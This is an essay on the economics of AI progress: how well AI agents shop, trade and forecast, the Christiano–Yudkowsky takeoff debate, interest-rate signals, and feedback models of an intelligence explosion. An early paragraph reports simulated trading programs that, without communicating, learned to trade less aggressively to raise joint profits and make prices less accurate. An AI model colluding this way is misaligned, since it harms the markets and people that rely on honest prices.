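Markets direct investment well only if buyers compare what is on offer. Magentic Marketplace (Microsoft and Arizona State University, November 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other AI agents sold to them. With ideal search results, the best models chose almost optimally for their customers. They did much worse as the number of options grew, and they strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. A seller gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering better quality. If real shopping agents behaved this way, firms would invest in answering faster rather than in making better products.

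Trading agents could also make prices less informative. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a financial market with learning programs as traders. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively on their information, which raised their joint profits and made prices less accurate. These programs were far simpler than language models, so the study shows only that this can happen.

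In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for a little over two weeks. Two made a profit and four lost money, with GPT-5 losing more than 60 per cent. The test was too short to separate skill from luck, and all six models are now out of date.

AI has done better at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. It scores each forecast by the square of its error, so lower is better, and an 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens. In October 2025, difficulty-adjusted scores averaged 0.081 for a group of people with outstanding forecasting records and 0.101 for the best language model. The model was already ahead of the general public, and the institute projected that AI would match the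 best human forecasters around the end of 2026, though with a wide margin of error.

Forecasts this good could help a firm decide how much stock to order or whether a rival's product will arrive on time. But the decision to build a power line or begin a 14-year drug trial depends on events much further in the future than those in most of the test questions. It would take decades to find out whether an AI predicts such events better than people do, and its owners would have to commit the money before they knew.

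## Using the answer to forecast AI progress

In a hypothetical example, an AI that doubles the speed of AI research costs $20 billion to build and is worth $200 billion to its owner. A year earlier, a weaker system that speeds research up by a fifth would have cost $10 billion and been worth $40 billion. If investors are good at spotting such opportunities, somebody will already have built the weaker system, and rivals will have similar ones. If investors overlook it, the first company to double the speed of research may be far ahead of everyone else. So two people who agree about the technology can make very different forecasts if they disagree about how well investors spot such opportunities.

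### The argument for gradual progress

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI progress would be gradual. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has had. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length online.

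Christiano argued that because developers try to make AI useful, its usefulness should rise in small steps, with investors funding each step that is worth its cost. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, it would almost certainly have been profitable six months earlier to raise half as much for a less capable one that could still transform the world.

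Heavy investment also makes it hard for one company to jump ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, years before many people expected it. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a field moves from individual programmers to a large laboratory. A company that invests $1 billion in a field where annual spending is $10 million may leap ahead, but the same $1 billion makes little difference where spending is already $100 billion.

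Christiano expected AI to take over from human researchers when it could improve AI about as fast as they do, because a much faster AI would have taken over sooner. The first doubling after that should take around a year rather than a few days, the next might take six months, and the one after that three. Progress would be extremely fast within two years, but people would have anticipated it.

### Yudkowsky's replies

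Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has precursors but denied that they need to have much effect. The Wright brothers had no earlier prototype that flew 80 per cent slower than their first aeroplane. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon.

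This objection doesn't depend on markets failing. An aeroplane that can't quite fly carries no passengers, so even perfectly informed investors would pay for it only as research. But some inventions were useful long before they worked well. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for most of a century before anyone built one that could pull a train.

AI for programming has so far looked more like the steam engine. In 2021 Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, would quickly reach somewhat less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be much surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. On Christiano's path, revenue would have been below $160 million a year by 2025. Late that year Anthropic said its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Christiano's guess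 was much too low as a guide to the market, but weaker coding assistants had found paying customers first, as he expected.

Yudkowsky's second reply was that institutions miss large opportunities. He described an imaginary world of sensible people in which factories for mRNA vaccines, unlike in the real world, stood ready when COVID-19 arrived, because somebody had calculated what they would be worth. The example is a good one, but vaccine makers could not charge for most of the benefit of speed, while a company whose AI speeds up its own research keeps much more of the gain. The weaving mills near Mumbai are a closer parallel to AI companies, since their owners passed up improvements that would have benefited them.

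He also argued that regulation would keep early AI from having much economic effect. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time goes on getting permission to sell it. A company about to build a dangerous AI might have the technology for a fully self-driving car, but regulators would not approve the car for years. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and chips left plenty of room for improvement, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse to build them.

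Regulation is a better reason to expect slow economic growth than a sudden takeoff. No regulator has to approve an AI before its developer uses it to write code or plan experiments, so the use of AI in AI research, the precursor that matters most to Christiano's argument, faces few regulatory delays. He accepted that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or could not, and began using it only after it had become much more powerful.

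### Secrets and spending

The day after the exchange began, Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano's forecast assumed there were no "secrets" about how to build advanced AI. The investor Peter Thiel uses that term for things that people could know but few do, and believes that innovators depend on them. On Christiano's assumption, nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, because other investors would already have put money into it.

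Yudkowsky accepted that some industries, such as chipmaking, work like this, but he thought most big technical advances happen where there is little investment. Even if companies spent a trillion dollars on AI research, he thought the decisive system might be an odd prototype from outside the main effort. Christiano replied that if such a prototype could appear suddenly, products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. They therefore disagree partly about technology, specifically whether a nearly complete AI is nearly as useful as a complete one, and partly about whether investors search widely enough to find it.

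Christiano later tied his forecast to this second question. In a comment on another part of their debate, he wrote that if takeoff turned out to be fast, human investment in AI research would most likely never have risen above 1 per cent. AI companies would then still make up only about 1 per cent of the economy when takeoff happened. He did not define the 1 per cent exactly, but he seems to have meant a share of total output.

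Spending on AI research is probably still below 1 per cent of world output, though nobody publishes a figure for it. The four largest technology companies plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026. That is 2.3 per cent of American output, but the companies sell their services worldwide, and it is only about 0.6 per cent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. Much of the money pays for equipment that serves customers rather than researchers, but the total leaves out researchers' pay and all spending by other companies. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, is about 0.2 per cent of American output. Taken literally, the condition that Christiano attached to a fast takeoff therefore still holds.

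The trend favours him, though. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected this spending to reach trillions before the most dramatic changes. He also expected revenues in the trillions. Yudkowsky said his own view more or less ruled this out. Investment has since grown enormously, but revenue is still far below a trillion dollars.

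Another of Christiano's predictions assumed too much competition. He thought that rivals would push down the very high prices Nvidia charged for its AI chips, and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chipmaker TSMC. By the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares had risen about eightfold and TSMC's by less than threefold. Nvidia's profits were public, and rich companies wanted a share of them. If companies can go four years without matching a visible opportunity, they could do the same with a less visible one in AI research.

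### What interest rates imply

If markets forecast well, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) should give some warning of transformative AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (first published in 2023). People who expect to be either much richer or dead in twenty years have less reason to save now. They would save less or borrow more, which should push real rates up. An investor who was sure that AI would soon transform the economy or kill everyone should therefore expect higher real rates, whichever outcome seemed more likely.

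The first part follows from the Ramsey rule, in which the interest rate equals impatience plus the product of growth and the curvature of utility. The second part works like extra impatience, because a payment is worthless to someone who does not live to receive it. Chow and his co-authors also found that long-term real rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth.

Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a real rate of roughly 2.5 per cent in 2025. With impatience of 1 per cent and curvature of 1, that rate fits expected growth of 1.5 per cent a year. Suppose investors think AI might raise growth to 20 per cent a year after ten years and keep it there for the next twenty. The table shows what they would pay today for an inflation-adjusted $100 due in 30 years.

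| Chance of the boom | Value today | Real rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $48 | 2.5% |
| 10% | $43 | 2.8% |
| 50% | $25 | 4.8% |
| Certain | $1.70 | 14.5% |

A one-in-ten chance of a boom hardly changes the interest rate. People would be so rich in a boom that an extra $100 would mean little to them, so nearly all of a bond's value comes from the possibility that no boom happens. A 10 per cent chance that everyone dies before the bond pays out would change the rate by almost the same amount. Rates of 2.5 per cent are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of an early transformation, but weak evidence that they have ruled one out.

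Someone who thinks markets are short-sighted has reason to give even this evidence less weight. A trader who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but might lose money for ten years before being proved right, and most professional traders have to show results much sooner. A bet on human extinction pays nothing after extinction. People who expect extinction could still gain by borrowing money and spending it now, but few can borrow large sums for 30 years at the government's rate. A mistake in these prices could therefore be inexploitable in Yudkowsky's sense.

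Data-centre spending and government borrowing can also raise interest rates, even if nobody expects transformative AI. And if people expect AI to take their jobs and enrich a few owners, they may save more, which would lower rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American rates typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Rates should have risen if each release made investors more confident of a boom or more afraid of extinction.

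High share prices and heavy investment in data centres are consistent with low interest rates, because investors can expect AI companies to become very profitable without expecting the whole economy to grow several times faster.

### How strong is the feedback?

Even if investors fund every good project, progress will not keep accelerating unless better AI raises the productivity of AI research enough. To estimate whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues extended the Jones model to AI by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an AI model of a given ability. If they need only a third as much, efficiency has tripled.

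Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, past improvements in efficiency make new ones easier or harder to find, as ideas do in any industry. In the second, greater efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find further improvements. The strength of the second loop is the product of two elasticities, one for each of these steps. Without more human labour or computing power, progress accelerates only if

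first loop + (efficiency to capability × capability to new improvements) > 1

If the first loop has a strength of 0.4 and the second loop's two elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and growth slows. Raising the second elasticity from 0.8 to 1.4 brings the total to 1.1, and growth speeds up.

To apply this condition to real data, Cunningham and his co-authors needed three numbers. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing power that developers use for research. The team therefore assumed that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. They measured capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. Given these first two numbers, each additional point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration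 to sustain itself.

The third number is the actual gain per point, which they could estimate only roughly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

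At 9 per cent, Yudkowsky's *k* would be a little over 0.5. Each improvement would then lead to a smaller one, and the total gain would level off at a little over twice the initial gain.

The 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a separate survey reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. The top of that range works out to 4.4 per cent a point. Research also needs computing power, which does not increase when programmers work faster. If staff account for a third of research costs, as one estimate of the cost of training models suggests, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research output by only about 1.6 times, or 3 per cent a point.

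But the required 15 per cent could also be too high. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and his co-authors list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the requirement would fall to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. The 9 per cent is also an average, and recent points may have added more. If one of the two doublings that make up the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, those points would have added 19 per cent each. Cunningham and his co-authors think the gain per point is rising, so their calculation does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

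Even if AI progress accelerates, the acceleration might not last. If training uses two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. AI may also get much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at the less tidy work that most of the economy needs. Some new algorithms help only in very large models, so developers may need more chips before they can benefit from them.

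The 15 per cent calculation leaves out further feedback loops that run through financial markets. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. These loops are stronger if investors recognise good opportunities quickly, and they might sustain an acceleration that better software alone could not. But money is limited. If the four largest companies doubled their $730 billion investment every year, they would be investing $11.7 trillion in 2030, more than a third of current American output.

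### Cheaper AI researchers and better ones

In the standard model, which treats AI progress as a single quantity, enough weak researchers can replace one outstanding researcher. This is implausible for work that the weak ones can't do at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

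Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and AI can do half of their tasks. Under the baseline assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still do the other half. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be more than 360-fold. But if the laboratory had only enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers, output could at most double, however many kinds of task the AI could do. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

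Tadepalli measured capability using time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Time horizons have recently doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimated from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work.

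Each measure then becomes a return on research effort, and both returns must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement in weak historical data. The finding that efficiency was the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations is more robust.

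This is consistent with the lower estimate from Cunningham and his co-authors, who asked whether today's AI improves research enough to sustain an acceleration now. Tadepalli asked what would eventually happen if past trends in efficiency and capability continued, which could include an acceleration that has not yet begun. His model could overstate the feedback because it leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be one of the most serious limits. But it could also understate the feedback, because it never lets AI do all the research and treats AI that is better than the best human researchers only as a gain in efficiency.

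A developer that makes its models cheaper to run can serve more customers with the same chips. It therefore has a strong commercial reason to improve efficiency, which seems to be what limits an acceleration in AI progress. Markets could thus strengthen the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, even if nobody invests with the aim of automating research.

Both models describe how much AI improves but include little about how long each round of improvement takes. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In a common type of model, growth faster than an exponential always reaches infinity at a fixed date. Ord showed that this results from the equation people usually choose. With a slightly different equation, progress can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at a fixed date. Progress reaches infinity by a fixed date only if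 the time needed to go round the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Christiano's example, in which successive doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months, shrinks in this way. If the pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within 24 months. But if testing and training kept every doubling to at least a month, progress would settle at twelve doublings a year. AI would still become 4,096 times as good each year by that measure, so a limit on speed would not make the process slow or safe. Ord does not expect anything real to become infinite. When a model predicts infinite progress by some date, he takes this as a sign that the model must stop fitting before then.

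### What developers measure

Developers can best measure this feedback, but their published figures are hard to interpret. According to Cunningham and his co-authors, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code does not mean proportionately more progress, because AI can make it easy to write code that adds little.

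Anthropic has also compared Claude's choices about research with those of its own staff. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model made better choices than the researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. This comparison comes closer to testing the judgement that research needs, although the result depends on which decisions Anthropic chose to compare.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. As Tadepalli explains, its staff sorted their work on model research into 378 categories and weighted each by the time people spent on it. They then used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated each category. Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check how particular tasks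 were rated or whether the automated tasks were the ones holding research back.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company did not give the starting share, and a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would mean much less than a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent. Still, computing power is scarce, and a company would be unlikely to devote so much more of it to tools its researchers found useless. The increase is evidence that OpenAI believes AI research assistants are useful, but its belief may differ from how useful they are.

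Surveys of staff are the weakest of these measures. In a 2025 experiment, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging how much the tools help.

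A better experiment would randomly assign research teams either a new model or the previous one, then measure how much each team improved the next system. Cunningham and his co-authors ask developers for trials like this, and for figures on how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI assistants. Developers have little commercial reason to publish these figures, because much of the benefit would go to forecasters and governments, and rivals might learn something useful.

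### Four combinations

In the table, investors are "efficient" if they notice profitable opportunities in AI early and fund them in proportion to their value, even if they ignore spillovers and danger. Feedback is "strong" if better AI improves AI research enough to sustain an acceleration. Inefficient investors may spend too much or too little, so their mistakes are harder to predict than their successes.

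| Markets and feedback | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, strong | Weaker research AIs earn large sums first. Investment and long-term real interest rates rise years ahead, and several developers stay close together as growth speeds up. | A system with enormous effects appears without profitable predecessors, or growth takes off while long-term rates stay low. |
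| Efficient, weak | AI improves roughly in line with spending on people and chips. Investment levels off when returns fall, and interest rates stay near normal. | Progress keeps speeding up after growth in staff and computing power has stopped. |
| Inefficient, strong | A small or unusual project finds an approach that others neglected and pulls far ahead, with little warning from interest rates or economic growth. | Large investors have crowded into every promising approach well before it works, and no developer's lead lasts more than a few months. |
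| Inefficient, weak | Companies overbuild in some areas and neglect others. AI spreads unevenly, and much of the gain comes from putting existing models to better use. | AI investments consistently earn ordinary returns with few neglected opportunities, or progress accelerates without more people or chips. |
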